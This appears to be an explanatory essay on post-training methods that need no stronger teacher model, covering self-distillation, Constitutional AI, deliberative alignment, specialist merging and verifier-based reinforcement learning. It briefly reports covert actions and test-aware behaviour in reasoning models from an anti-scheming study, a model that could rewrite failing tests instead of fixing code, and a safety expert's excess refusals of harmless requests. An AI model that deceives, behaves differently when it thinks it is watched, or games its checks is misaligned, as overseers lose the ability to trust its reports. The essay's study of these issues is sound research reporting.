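When a student has written 01, the last toss is equally likely to make the string 010 or 011, and the teacher gives a higher probability to whichever bit the toss produces at the third position. The student sets its probabilities before that toss, so it can do no better than match the teacher's average, which is a half for each bit. The same thing happens at every other position, because the last toss is independent of the earlier ones. The student already gives each bit a probability of a half, so training leaves it unchanged.

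Feng and colleagues also give a general formula. Let $q$ be the teacher's distribution, which depends on the extra information, and let $\bar q$ be its average over everything the extra information could be, given what the student has seen so far. For any student $p$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\bar q)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\bar q\,\|\,p)\big].$$

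Training can reduce only the second term. In the example, the first term is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69 nats per token, and the second is zero from the start. The divergence between teacher and student can therefore be large even when the student has nothing to learn.

Unlike the result of a coin toss, a worked solution is determined by the problem. A student that can work it out could predict the teacher's probabilities and match them. But if the student can't, it will find the teacher's choices hard to predict, much like a coin toss. It may then average over problems that look alike to it, or memorise what the teacher favoured on each training problem.

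Feng and colleagues designed their own method to make the teacher's advice easier to use. They show the teacher the student's whole attempt and train the teacher to correct failed attempts while staying close to the student. With this method, Qwen3-1.7B averaged 48.4% on the same three contests, compared with 42.8% with ordinary self-distillation. Either change alone added less than 0.6 points. The 4-billion-parameter model gained only 0.8 points, in a single run.

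### Does the student use the information?

In *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?* (2026), Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues retested two of the January methods and found much less benefit. Hübotter and colleagues had trained and tested the model on the same programming problems, hiding half of each problem's tests during training. Adhinarta and colleagues instead set aside half of the problems entirely.

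| Model | GRPO, change on new problems | Self-distillation, change on new problems | Self-distillation, change on training problems with hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +3.7 | −2.5 | +18.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | +4.9 | −0.5 | +17.2 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +2.6 | −9.9 | +16.7 |

The self-distilled models had learned to solve the training problems but little that helped with other problems. The science and tool-use results were better, since the original experiment had used separate test questions. Qwen3-8B improved about as much with self-distillation as with GRPO on the subject it was trained on. But after self-distillation on one science, its average score on the other subjects fell by 7 to 17 points, while GRPO slightly raised it.

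The mathematics results have another explanation. Zhao and colleagues' teacher saw the solution and also used Qwen3's thinking mode, in which the model reasons at length, while the student answered directly. Adhinarta and colleagues tested the effects of these two differences separately by removing the solution, replacing it with the solution to a different problem, or turning off the teacher's thinking mode. The table gives Qwen3-8B's average scores on the three contests.

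| Teacher's mode | Solution shown to the teacher | Student answers directly | Student reasons at length |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 19.3 | 63.1 |
| Thinking | Correct | 33.1 | 65.0 |
| Thinking | None | 44.6 | 65.3 |
| Thinking | For another problem | 33.2 | 65.1 |
| Direct | Correct | 19.5 | 64.6 |

Taking the solution away from the teacher did no harm, and it helped a lot with direct answers. Turning off the teacher's thinking mode removed almost all of the improvement in direct answers. The student had mostly learned to reason at length when it was supposed to answer immediately, and it often wrote the marker that ends a block of reasoning. That improvement therefore came from copying a mode that uses more computation, and the solution contributed little.

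The researchers also compared the direction of each method's first training step with the direction that would raise scores on new mathematics problems. On the Qwen3 models, the first step pointed slightly the wrong way for every version of Zhao and colleagues' method. This comparison covers only that tiny step, and some of those versions went on to raise scores considerably, so the scores in the table are better evidence of what the student learned in the end.

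*What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* compared six versions of each solution, from the bare answer to the complete reasoning, and found a small benefit at most. After 100 steps, Qwen3-1.7B had improved by 1.8 points with no solution, 1.7 with the answer to a different problem and 3.1 with a polished solution. The advantage of the polished solution was no longer statistically significant after correction for testing six versions. SmolLM3-3B, from another model family, gained two points more with the complete reasoning than without it after 50 steps, but by step 100 it was worse than the original model in both cases.

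These results weaken the case that an answer key can replace a stronger teacher, at least for small models learning mathematics from complete solutions. They are less relevant to hints aimed at a single mistake, as in Cursor's method. Larger models might also make better use of the extra information. Hübotter and colleagues found bigger gains with larger models, but they measured them on the programming test that reused its training problems.

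### What to show a reasoning model

Robert and Qader report losses of up to 17% of the starting score from self-distillation with full solutions in models that already reason at length. The likely reason is that a teacher model that is given the solution doesn't need to hesitate, so it gives a low probability to words such as "wait" and "maybe", and the student learns to use them less. But the student doesn't have the solution, so it still needs to stop and check its work, and these words often mark where it does.

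The evidence for that explanation is mixed. *What Does Privileged Information Add* found that the teacher lowered the probability of such words whether training helped or did harm. Reducing this downward pressure barely changed how often the student used them. Changing the student's training answers had a clearer effect. With the same problems and solutions, training on short, direct answers improved both models after 50 steps, while training on long reasoning made them worse.

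Robert and Qader propose that information is safe to show the teacher if the student could reconstruct it from the input it will have in use. They borrow the idea from robotics, where one experiment used a driving program that had an exact map of its surroundings to teach another that had only a camera. This worked because the student could recover the relevant parts of the map from the camera image. By this rule, a final answer is risky because the student can't predict it, while a plan or a comment on a specific error is safer.

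The cited comparisons mostly agree. In one, giving the teacher a critique that kept the student's correct steps and rewrote only the wrong ones scored 5.3 points higher than giving it the reference solution. The critique came from a separate model, so a frontier developer would need a good critic. In another, where a strong model taught a weaker one, the score was 71.3% when the teacher was given step-by-step hints, 63.0% when it was given nothing extra, and 59.5% when it was given only the final answer.

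No single kind of information is always best. *AVSD* (2026) shows the teacher a full solution, part of a solution and the final answer in turn, then relies mainly on the changes in probability that all three support. With this method, Qwen3-8B averaged 3.1 points more on the mathematics contests than with the best alternative. Combining the three kinds of information probably reduces the influence of details that appear in only one of them.

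A model's average score can also rise while its answers become less varied. In one experiment that Robert and Qader describe, self-distillation raised Qwen3-8B's success rate on a single attempt from 71.9% to 73.4%, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts fell from 83.6% to 78.5%. The researchers had shown the teacher correct answers sampled from the student, and these usually took the student's most common approach, so training made its less common correct approaches even rarer.

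### Putting a prompt into the model

The developer of the first well-behaved model has no aligned teacher to copy, so it has to describe the behavior it wants. In 2021 Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic did this with a prompt in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. The prompt contained 14 invented conversations, totaling about 4,600 words, in which an assistant was helpful, honest and harmless. A base model given this prompt behaved much more like such an assistant.

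The researchers then trained the model to behave the same way without the prompt, a process they called context distillation. If $C$ is the prompt and $X$ is some later text, training reduces

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(X \mid C)\,\|\,p(X)\big).$$

The trained model did about as well on tests of conduct as the original did with the 4,600-word prompt, and no longer needed the prompt before every conversation. The prompt worked better on larger models. It lowered the programming scores of small ones, apparently by confusing them, but slightly raised those of the largest.

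Context distillation avoids the difficulty in Feng and colleagues' example. The prompt is the same in every conversation, so the teacher's average equals the teacher itself, and the first term in their formula is zero. The student can therefore, in principle, match the teacher exactly. Worked solutions, however, change from one problem to the next. This is a good reason to expect self-distillation to be more reliable for general conduct than for hard mathematics.

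### From principles to training data

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced example conversations with written principles. In the first stage, a model that people had trained to be helpful, but not harmless, answered prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. It then criticised its answer using a principle chosen at random from a set of 16, rewrote the answer, and repeated this several times. The principles included instructions to point out ways the answer was harmful, unethical or illegal. The researchers then fine-tuned a model on the rewritten answers.

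In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote pairs of answers, and a model picked the better one in each pair according to a principle. The researchers used about 183,000 of these comparisons to train a reward model for reinforcement learning. People supplied the comparisons for helpfulness but no labels for harmlessness. In human evaluations, the resulting model was less harmful than models Anthropic had trained on human judgments of both qualities. It was also less evasive, since it tended to explain its objections when it declined a request.

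No better-behaved model was involved, so the experiment is direct evidence against premise 2 as it applies to conduct. The model supplied both the improved answers and the verdicts, although such a judge may miss the same flaws as the model it judges. The developer contributed a short list of principles, in addition to the human work that had already made the model helpful.

OpenAI took a different approach with its reasoning models, described in *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, 2024). It showed a model the relevant part of its safety policy and asked it to reason about the policy before answering. A judge with access to the policy selected the best examples. OpenAI then removed the policy from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on the selected reasoning and answers, so the model had to recall the rules. Finally, OpenAI trained the model with reinforcement learning,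 using rewards from a judge that also had access to the policy.

Constitutional AI uses the principles to produce better answers, but the final model may never learn what the principles say. Deliberative alignment teaches the model the rules and how to apply them. OpenAI reported that its o1 models resisted more attempts to trick them into giving harmful answers than GPT-4o did, while refusing fewer harmless requests. The benefits extended to kinds of attack that weren't in the training data. People had to write a detailed policy, but they didn't have to write the example answers.

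### Written principles in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 OpenAI extended the method beyond refusals in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, written with Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. The two organisations wrote a short specification prohibiting covert actions, such as withholding or distorting important information, and trained two reasoning models to reason about it. Across a wide range of tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

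Some of that improvement may come from awareness of being tested rather than from better values. The trained models more often mentioned that they might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness made covert actions less likely. Some serious failures also remained. Still, the experiment shows that a developer can sharply change how its own reasoning models behave in tests by writing down what it wants, without a better-behaved model to copy.

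Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. It is much longer than the 2022 list and mostly explains the reasons for the conduct it describes, because Anthropic generally prefers good judgment to strict rules. Anthropic says it uses the document at several stages of training. Claude uses it to write training data, including conversations in which the constitution is relevant, answers that fit its values, and rankings of possible answers. Anthropic also trains the model on stories and other documents about Claude, in the same way it trains on ordinary text in pretraining.

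In these methods, the informed model plays several of the roles a stronger teacher would, writing better answers, judging them and providing examples of conduct. But Anthropic's announcement doesn't include measurements of how much each use of the constitution contributes, so outsiders can't tell which parts of the method matter most.

### Do principles supply values?

To follow a short list of principles, a model needs knowledge that the list doesn't contain. To avoid harm, for example, it has to know which chemicals are dangerous to mix and what might humiliate a grieving person, and it learns this mostly in pretraining. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) tested an extreme case in which the only principle was, roughly, to do what is best for humanity. The largest models became fairly harmless with this principle alone, though more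 detailed principles gave finer control over particular kinds of harm.

A model can learn what kindness is without behaving kindly. A base model can continue a cruel conversation as readily as a gentle one, and the principles determine which kind of conduct becomes usual after training. In this sense, the developer chooses the values, while most of the knowledge needed to act on them comes from the model. A specification can also contain information the model couldn't infer, such as a company's rule about which requests should get a partial answer. Shenfeld and colleagues showed that self-distillation can teach facts of this sort. They used it to train a model on articles about natural disasters that happened after its pretraining ended.

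The choice may be less independent of other developers than it appears. Pretraining text now includes many conversations with chatbots and discussions of how they should behave, so a new model may have picked up much of an older chatbot's conduct before anyone shows it a constitution. To test this, researchers could repeat the controls from the mathematics experiments, removing the principles or replacing them with irrelevant ones while keeping the rest of the training the same. Any good conduct that remained would have come from somewhere other than the principles.

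Principles also can't give the model an ability it lacks. If a model can't recognise that a harmless-looking request is one step in making a weapon, a rule against helping to make weapons won't reveal the danger. Its revised answer will contain the same mistake, and the same model acting as judge may approve it, whereas a more capable teacher might have noticed. Written principles can therefore replace a teacher's example of how to behave better than they can replace its judgment in cases the model doesn't understand.

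## Specialised, earlier and weaker models as teachers

A developer can make a model a better teacher by giving it a worked solution or a written policy to read, or by training a copy of it further in one domain. The specialised copy is no larger than the original and may be worse at most other things, but it can give useful feedback on every token within its domain. Hugging Face reports that most frontier laboratories turned to such teachers in 2026. Its examples are all open models, so it is less clear how much Anthropic, Google and OpenAI rely on specialised teachers.

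### Merging specialists into one model

Developers train specialist models separately because reinforcement learning in one domain tends to erode skills from another. They must then combine the skills in a single model. *MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes and tests the usual method, multi-teacher on-policy distillation.

The developer fine-tunes a base model on a broad range of examples, makes a copy for each domain and trains each copy into a specialist by reinforcement learning. Another copy of the fine-tuned model becomes the student. The student answers prompts from every domain, and the developer passes each answer to the matching specialist. The developer then trains the student to match the specialist's probabilities, as in ordinary on-policy distillation. Each answer has only one teacher, so the student doesn't get conflicting targets for the same text.

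Ma and colleagues merged three specialists that they had trained from Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion parameters.

| Domain | Before | Specialist | Merged model | Share of the specialist's gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (AIME 2025 and 2026) | 50.0 | 59.2 | 58.4 | 91% |
| Instruction following (two tests) | 63.4 | 87.0 | 85.9 | 95% |
| Software engineering (SWE-bench Verified) | 35.8 | 51.2 | 50.4 | 95% |

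The last column divides the merged model's gain by the specialist's. For software engineering, this is $(50.4-35.8)/(51.2-35.8)$, or 95%.

On average, the merged model kept 94% of the gains, compared with 88% for reinforcement learning on all three domains at once and 82% for fine-tuning the student on the specialists' text. Distillation also needed far fewer answers from the student, about 25,000 to 30,000 in two of the domains, compared with at least 150,000 for mixed reinforcement learning. But that count excludes the 150,000 to 175,000 answers that each specialist wrote during its own training. The clearer benefit is that separate teams can train specialists at the same time, and a failed run affects only one specialist.

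### How much survives in large models

Companies have used the method on much larger models, as described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), Upstage's *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) and Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). These designs differ mainly in the number of teachers and in what else the student learns from.

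| Model | Developer | Teachers | Distinctive choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | More than ten | Compares student and teacher on every possible token |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | Xiaomi | Specialists in six areas, and the student itself | Adds a reward for good results |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Nvidia | More than ten | Distils before training the specialists and repeatedly afterwards |
| Solar Open 2 | Upstage | Twelve | Uses no reward, and one answer per prompt |
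| Beam | Reflection | One for reasoning and agentic tasks, one for alignment | Lets both teachers supervise some kinds of task |

Xiaomi and Reflection published scores for the teachers as well as the student, and the table shows a selection. Reflection's comparison doesn't include the student's scores before the merge.

| Model and test | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
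| MiMo-V2-Flash, AIME 2025 | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| MiMo-V2-Flash, LiveCodeBench | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| MiMo-V2-Flash, SWE-bench Verified | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| MiMo-V2-Flash, BrowseComp (web research) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
| Beam, SWE-bench Verified | – | 80.6 | 81.1 |
| Beam, DeepSWE (programming) | – | 43.4 | 40.2 |
| Beam, AIME 2026 | – | 97.3 | 96.9 |
| Beam, LongBench v2 (long documents) | – | 63.1 | 66.8 |

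Most of the specialists' skill transferred, but MiMo-V2-Flash kept less than a third of its teacher's gain in web research. It also lost 3.9 points in creative writing, where it was its own teacher, so learning from the specialists may have interfered with a skill that none of them taught.

Some merged models beat their teachers. Xiaomi also trained its student with rewards for good results, so the student could improve in ways its teachers hadn't. Beam's student learned only from its teachers' probabilities. Its gains may come from combining their skills, or partly from chance.

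Upstage deliberately left out the reward, accepting that its student would probably not surpass the specialists. Without a reward, Upstage could train on one answer per prompt, whereas GRPO needs a group of answers, and the student had no score to exploit. A specialist that had learned to exploit the reward in its own training could still pass that behaviour on to the student.

Developers also disagree about how much of the teacher's distribution the student needs. DeepSeek argues that using only the token the student chose gives noisy estimates and often makes training unstable. Comparing whole distributions takes a lot of memory, so DeepSeek, Upstage and Reflection store a smaller set of numbers from which they can reconstruct the teacher's probabilities. For Solar Open 2, they store 4,096 numbers per token instead of 196,608. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation*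 (2026) suggests that the extra information may matter more when one student has many teachers. But in Ma and colleagues' experiment with three teachers, using the 64 tokens to which each teacher gave the highest probability worked slightly worse than using the student's chosen token alone.

### Why a closely related teacher can be better

Ma and colleagues also replaced their mathematics specialist with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a much larger model that was better at mathematics. The student's score on the 2026 AIME fell from 54.5% before distillation to 51.6%, whereas learning from the specialist had raised it to 65.3%. When they used the teacher's 64 most likely tokens, training collapsed and the score fell below 1%.

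The larger model was too unlike the student. At the start of training, the divergence between them was about 0.19 nats per token, compared with 0.04 for the specialist, and most of the larger model's feedback marked the student's tokens as unlikely without leading it to better ones. Qwen's developers used this same large model to teach small ones, but they first fine-tuned the small models on larger models' text, so preparing the student better might have made the larger model an effective teacher here. Even so, premise 2 is wrong about this case, because a same-size specialist supplied useful token-by-token feedback that a stronger model didn't.

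Nvidia's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a way to limit the penalty when a teacher strongly disagrees with the student. In the second stage of the merge, the target is a mixture of 20% specialist and 80% frozen student. If the specialist gives a token almost no probability, the ordinary penalty can grow without limit. The mixture still gives the token at least 80% of the frozen student's probability, so the penalty stops at about $\ln 0.8$, or −0.22.

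Specialists can also drift too far from the model they came from. Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Consolidate*, merged six specialists that had gone through large-scale fine-tuning as well as reinforcement learning. Plain multi-teacher distillation recovered only 30% of the specialists' average gain, while the paper's own method recovered 97%. That method starts from the average of the student's and specialists' parameters, trains on problems that a specialist solves and the student doesn't, and adds a frozen copy of the starting model as a teacher to protect existing skills. The specialists' average gain was only 3.6 points, though, so these percentages magnify small differences.

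### Merging without training

If the specialists have stayed close to their common base, a developer may not need to train the merged model. Yang, Fan and colleagues showed this in *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (October 2026) with two 7-billion-parameter specialists from the Olmo 3 family, one in mathematics and one in programming.

A network consists largely of layers that multiply their inputs by a table of numbers, called weights. Yang and colleagues choose each layer's new weights so that it reproduces, as nearly as possible, each specialist's output on the inputs that specialist meets when reading its own answers. This is a least-squares problem with an exact solution. For a layer with a single input, the merged change to the weight is

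$$\Delta = \frac{g_1\Delta_1 + g_2\Delta_2}{g_1+g_2},$$

where $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ are the specialists' changes and $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the average squares of the input in their answers. Suppose the mathematics specialist raised a weight by 0.10 and the coding specialist lowered it by 0.10. Adding or averaging the changes would cancel them. If the average square is 9 in mathematics and 1 in programming, the formula gives an increase of 0.08, which mostly preserves the change where it matters.

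| Olmo 3 7B model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HumanEval+ (programming) | Mean of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 15.8 | 10.0 | 45.7 | 31.6 |
| Mathematics specialist | 50.0 | 43.3 | 71.3 | 59.8 |
| Coding specialist | 26.7 | 30.0 | 86.0 | 53.6 |
| Merged, no training | 50.0 | 38.3 | 84.1 | 61.1 |

The merge took a few GPU hours per specialist. On the 2025 AIME, it did better than adding the specialists' changes together only when the researchers removed answers in which a specialist had fallen into a repetitive loop. The remaining five-point gap between the merged model and the specialist on that test may be due to their different number formats, since the two matched when the researchers ran them in the same format.

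Other experiments suggest merging weights is a good start but often not enough. In *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an equal-weight merge of five specialists in image tasks closed 74% of the gap between the base model and the best specialist in each domain. Fifty steps of distillation then closed 67% of the remaining gap. For Liang and colleagues' more distant specialists, the best weight merge recovered only 42% of the gain.

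### Where the specialists' ability comes from

All of these methods need specialists that are already good at something. The specialists usually acquire their skills through reinforcement learning, which depends on a source of rewards. Merging then combines and preserves those skills. For example, in their second round, Ma and colleagues trained new mathematics and instruction-following specialists from the merged model, which raised the average share of the original gains from 94% to 103%. Distilling these specialists gave a merged model with 99%.

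Distillation may transfer skills better than facts. In the synthetic experiments of *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026), students learned to carry out a new procedure correctly more than 95% of the time, but got no more than about 30% of answers right when these depended on facts that only the teacher had. The teacher assigned high probability to the correct digits, while the student spread its probability over candidates it couldn't distinguish. A specialist trained on new medical research might therefore pass on a way of reasoning about a diagnosis but few of the findings. However, Shenfeld and colleagues did teach a model new facts by self-distillation.

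### Merging good conduct

A model that specialises in good conduct can serve as the teacher in place of the well-behaved chatbot that an academic would copy. Reflection trained Beam's alignment expert with a version of OpenAI's deliberative alignment, using a judge that rewarded refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. During the merge, this expert was the only teacher for the safety prompts.

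Merging changed the expert's behaviour. Reinforcement learning had made the expert refuse harmful requests 8.3% more often than the fine-tuned model and answer harmless ones 10.5% less often. Merging then lowered the rate of refusing harmful requests by 4.4% and raised the rate of answering harmless ones by 9.9%. If these changes compound, the merged model refused harmful requests about 3.5% more often than the fine-tuned model, so it lost more than half of the expert's improvement. It also lost most of the unwanted caution, which many users would consider a good trade, but a developer can't assume that the merged model is as safe as the expert that taught it.

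Reflection also looked for "split-braining", in which a merged model behaves like one teacher or the other depending on how the prompt looks. It placed hard reasoning problems inside ordinary conversations, and the model still reasoned well. But models sometimes ignored small changes to a prompt, such as a request for a different output format, and needed stronger cues before they behaved as the alignment expert had taught. A model with this problem could behave well in chat and less well in a long programming task, so safety tests should cover both.

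In early versions, an alignment expert with 501 billion parameters wrongly refused harmless requests about half as often as one with 100 billion parameters trained on the same data, though it did slightly worse on harmful requests. A specialist the same size as the student can teach it how to behave, but a larger teacher may still judge borderline cases better.

### Earlier checkpoints

An earlier version of a model can teach it a skill it has since lost. The Chinese company Z.ai trained GLM-5 in several stages, including reinforcement learning for reasoning and then for general abilities. According to *GLM-5* (2026), each stage could erode what the model had learned before, so the developers ended with a stage of on-policy distillation. In this stage, the model learned from the final checkpoints of earlier stages, using prompts from each checkpoint's own reinforcement learning.

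That choice of prompts matters because an earlier checkpoint is safe to copy only where it is still better than the current model. Thinking Machines used one to restore a model's instruction-following, but Li and colleagues' student lost its gains in mathematics by copying its earlier version.

Nvidia also uses earlier checkpoints to prevent losses. Liang and colleagues note that Nemotron 3 Ultra learned from an earlier version of itself in areas that no specialist covered. For Nemotron 3.5 Super, four specialists supplied 90% of the training, and the other 10% kept the student close to an earlier version of itself. Earlier checkpoints need no extra training because the developer already has them. They can preserve or restore good conduct, but only if the model once had it.

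### Learning from a weaker teacher's labels

OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, by Burns and colleagues, asked whether a strong model could learn from a teacher that was worse at the task itself. The researchers trained a small model on correct labels, used it to label new examples, and fine-tuned a larger model on those labels, mistakes included. They compared the result with the same large model trained on correct labels, which served as a ceiling. Their measure was the performance gap recovered:

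$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak teacher}}.$$

If the weak teacher scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered 15 of the 20 points between the teacher and the ceiling, or 75%. A student that copied all the teacher's mistakes would also score 60% and recover none.

The students usually outperformed their teachers. On language tasks, GPT-4 trained by a roughly GPT-2-level model could perform close to GPT-3.5's level if training also encouraged it to trust its own confident answers. When the task was to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, plain fine-tuning recovered only about 10% of the gap. This is discouraging for alignment because reward models make the same prediction.

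The strong model could improve on its labels because it had learned much of what it needed in pretraining, and the labels mainly indicated which task to perform. This may work less well with human teachers because, as Burns and colleagues point out, a model trained on human writing may imitate human mistakes more easily than those of a small model. A developer whose model has surpassed every available teacher also can't measure the gap recovered, because nobody has the correct labels needed to establish the ceiling.

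### Learning from the difference between two weak models

A weak model's improvement can be more instructive than its answers. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, trained a strong student on the difference between a weak model before and after reinforcement learning. If $q_{\text{before}}$ and $q_{\text{after}}$ are the weak model's probabilities at those two points, each token $y_t$ in the student's answer earns

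$$\log q_{\text{after}}(y_t) - \log q_{\text{before}}(y_t).$$

Suppose reinforcement learning raised the weak model's probability for a useful token from 0.2 to 0.4, and the student's probability is already 0.6. With ordinary distillation, the token's reward would be $\ln(0.4/0.6)$, or about −0.4, which would make the student worse by lowering its probability for the token. With the new method, the reward is $\ln(0.4/0.2)$, or about +0.7, which raises that probability further. A second term keeps the student close to its starting point.

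This difference stands in for the original reward. If reinforcement learning has found the best balance between earning reward $r$ and staying close to the starting model, then for any complete answer

$$\log\frac{q_{\text{after}}}{q_{\text{before}}} = \frac{r}{\beta} - \log Z,$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the pull towards the starting model and $Z$ is the same for every answer to a given prompt. The two weak models therefore contain a record of which answers the verifier rewarded.

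On the 2024 AIME, a weak teacher that scored 51.3% raised a 7-billion-parameter student from 56.7% to 63.1%. Ordinary distillation from the same teacher lowered the student's score to about 50%. Qwen3-4B, which was already far ahead of the teacher, improved from 72.5% to 77.6%. The method could save a frontier developer a lot of money, because the developer could run the expensive reinforcement learning on a small model. But the 7-billion-parameter student and its teacher both came from models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, so a much stronger model had already shaped their reasoning. It is also unclear whether a small model's improvement would guide a stronger student correctly on problems that the small model can't solve at all.

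Geng and colleagues make a similar claim about preference data. Their delta learning hypothesis is that a student can learn from the difference in quality between two answers even if both are worse than its own. Training Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to imitate weaker models' answers lowered its scores, but training it to prefer the better of two weak answers raised them. In a larger experiment, they paired answers from a 3-billion-parameter model with answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter one and always marked the larger model's as better. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs matched Tülu 3, whose recipe used GPT-4o as a judge.

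This probably works because the two weak models share many faults, which cancel out in the comparison, while the larger one is more often correct, clear or complete. The student learns from that difference and can become better than either teacher. The method needs no stronger model to write the answers and no judge to read them. But if the larger model's answers are also longer or more flattering, the student will learn to prefer those qualities too. The differences between two much weaker models may also have little to do with the mistakes a frontier model still makes.

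### Small models' data for larger models

Nvidia used Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, a much smaller and weaker model from Mistral, to write the first round of training conversations for Nemotron-4 340B, Nvidia's largest model in 2024. An early version of Nemotron trained on them outperformed Mixtral, so Nvidia used that version to write better conversations for the next one. Nvidia called this iterative weak-to-strong alignment and concluded that the teacher had not limited how good the student could become. The process also involved filtering and a reward model trained on human judgments, so the improvement did not come only from the weak teacher.

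OpenAI has described something similar for a frontier model, GPT-4.5, which was its largest when released in February 2025. OpenAI said that new alignment techniques had let it train larger models with data derived from smaller ones. It credited these techniques with making GPT-4.5 easier to steer, better at understanding nuance and more natural in conversation. OpenAI didn't publish the data or measure its effect separately. But these are improvements in how the model behaves, and a smaller model can demonstrate good behaviour even if it knows less and reasons worse than the model it helps train.

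## Programs and tools that check answers

The specialist models that companies merge into one mostly got their skills from reinforcement learning, which needs a source of rewards. In mathematics and programming, that source can be a verifier, which marks each attempt so that training can make successful ones more common. A program that compares a number with an answer key, or runs code on test inputs, doesn't have to be able to solve the problem. It can mark the strongest model's answers as easily as a weak model's, so it is an obvious challenge to premise 2, the claim that only a more capable model can supply what distillation supplies.

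### From marks to an update

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, an algorithm that uses these marks to update the model. An older algorithm, PPO, trains an extra network to predict how well an answer will score, and reinforces answers that score higher than predicted. GRPO does not use this network. Instead, it calculates an answer's advantage as the number of standard deviations its reward lies above or below the mean for a group of answers to the same question.

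Suppose a model attempts a problem eight times and gets it right twice. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75}$, or about 0.433. Each correct attempt has an advantage of $0.75/0.433$, or +1.73, and each wrong one has $-0.25/0.433$, or −0.58. Training then raises the probability of every token in the two correct attempts and lowers it for every token in the six wrong ones.

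| Correct attempts out of eight | Advantage of each correct attempt | Advantage of each wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A correct answer gets a larger advantage when fewer answers in its group are correct. If all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, the model learns nothing, because no answer's score differs from the mean. Lambert notes that developers often sample far more answers per prompt with GRPO than with other methods, because an answer's advantage depends entirely on its group.

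The full update also limits how far the model can move. If $\rho_i$ is the probability of answer $i$ under the new model divided by its probability when the model wrote it, training increases

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}).$$

The clip function keeps $\rho_i$ within the stated range. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a correct answer gets no further credit once its probability has risen by 20%, which limits how much a single lucky group can change the model. The last term pulls the model $p$ towards a reference version, $p_{\text{ref}}$. When DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1, it set $\beta$ to only 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps, so the model could move far from where it started.

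### Learning without demonstrations

After Llama 3 405B failed to improve by training on its own code, Meta used programs to check that code. The model wrote a solution to each programming problem, and a parser and other tools looked for errors such as variables with no value. The model also wrote unit tests, which Meta ran on the solution. If anything failed, Meta gave the model the error messages and had it try again. Meta then fine-tuned the model only on the conversations that ended in a pass. This produced about a million programming conversations. Roughly 20% of the solutions were wrong at first but passed after correction.

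Running the model's code provided evidence from outside the model about whether the code worked. This evidence was imperfect, because the model could respond to a failed test by changing the test instead of the program, and a wrong program could pass a test that contained the same mistake.

DeepSeek relied much more on verifiers to train R1-Zero. The team started from a base model, skipped supervised fine-tuning, and told the model only to write its reasoning and then its answer, each between set markers. Programs compared mathematical answers with a key, ran code on test cases and checked the format. Over 10,400 steps of 512 attempts each, the model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, close to R1's 79.8%. Taking a majority vote over 16 attempts raised it to 86.7%.

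R1-Zero's answers also grew much longer during training, as the model increasingly checked its own work and tried other approaches. The team left examples of this behavior out of post-training because it suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model tried, according to *DeepSeek-R1*. But the base model was pretrained on an enormous amount of human writing, so it didn't learn mathematics only from having its answers marked right or wrong.

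### Proofs that a program can check

Mathematicians can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, which lets a program check that every step follows from earlier ones. This check is exact and doesn't need a short final answer to compare with a key, so it also works for problems that nobody has solved.

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released separate proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that Leslie Valiant proposed in 1979. It concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. If the rows of the table are $a, b$ and $c, d$, the determinant is $ad - bc$ and the permanent is $ad + bc$. Fast methods exist for calculating the determinant of a large table. The conjecture is that no comparably fast method using only additions and multiplications exists for the permanent.

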